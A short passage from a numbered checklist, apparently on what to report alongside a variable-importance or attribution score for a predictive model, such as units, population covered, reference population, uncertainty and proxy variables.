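3. Whether the score explains a prediction or a loss, and in what units.
4. The person, subgroup or population it covers.
5. How the method removed the variable, and whether it removed other variables at the same time.
6. The reference population, and why it suits the question.
7. The data and the number of cases, with a measure of uncertainty.
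8. Any close substitutes or proxies for the variable, including protected variables that the model does not use.
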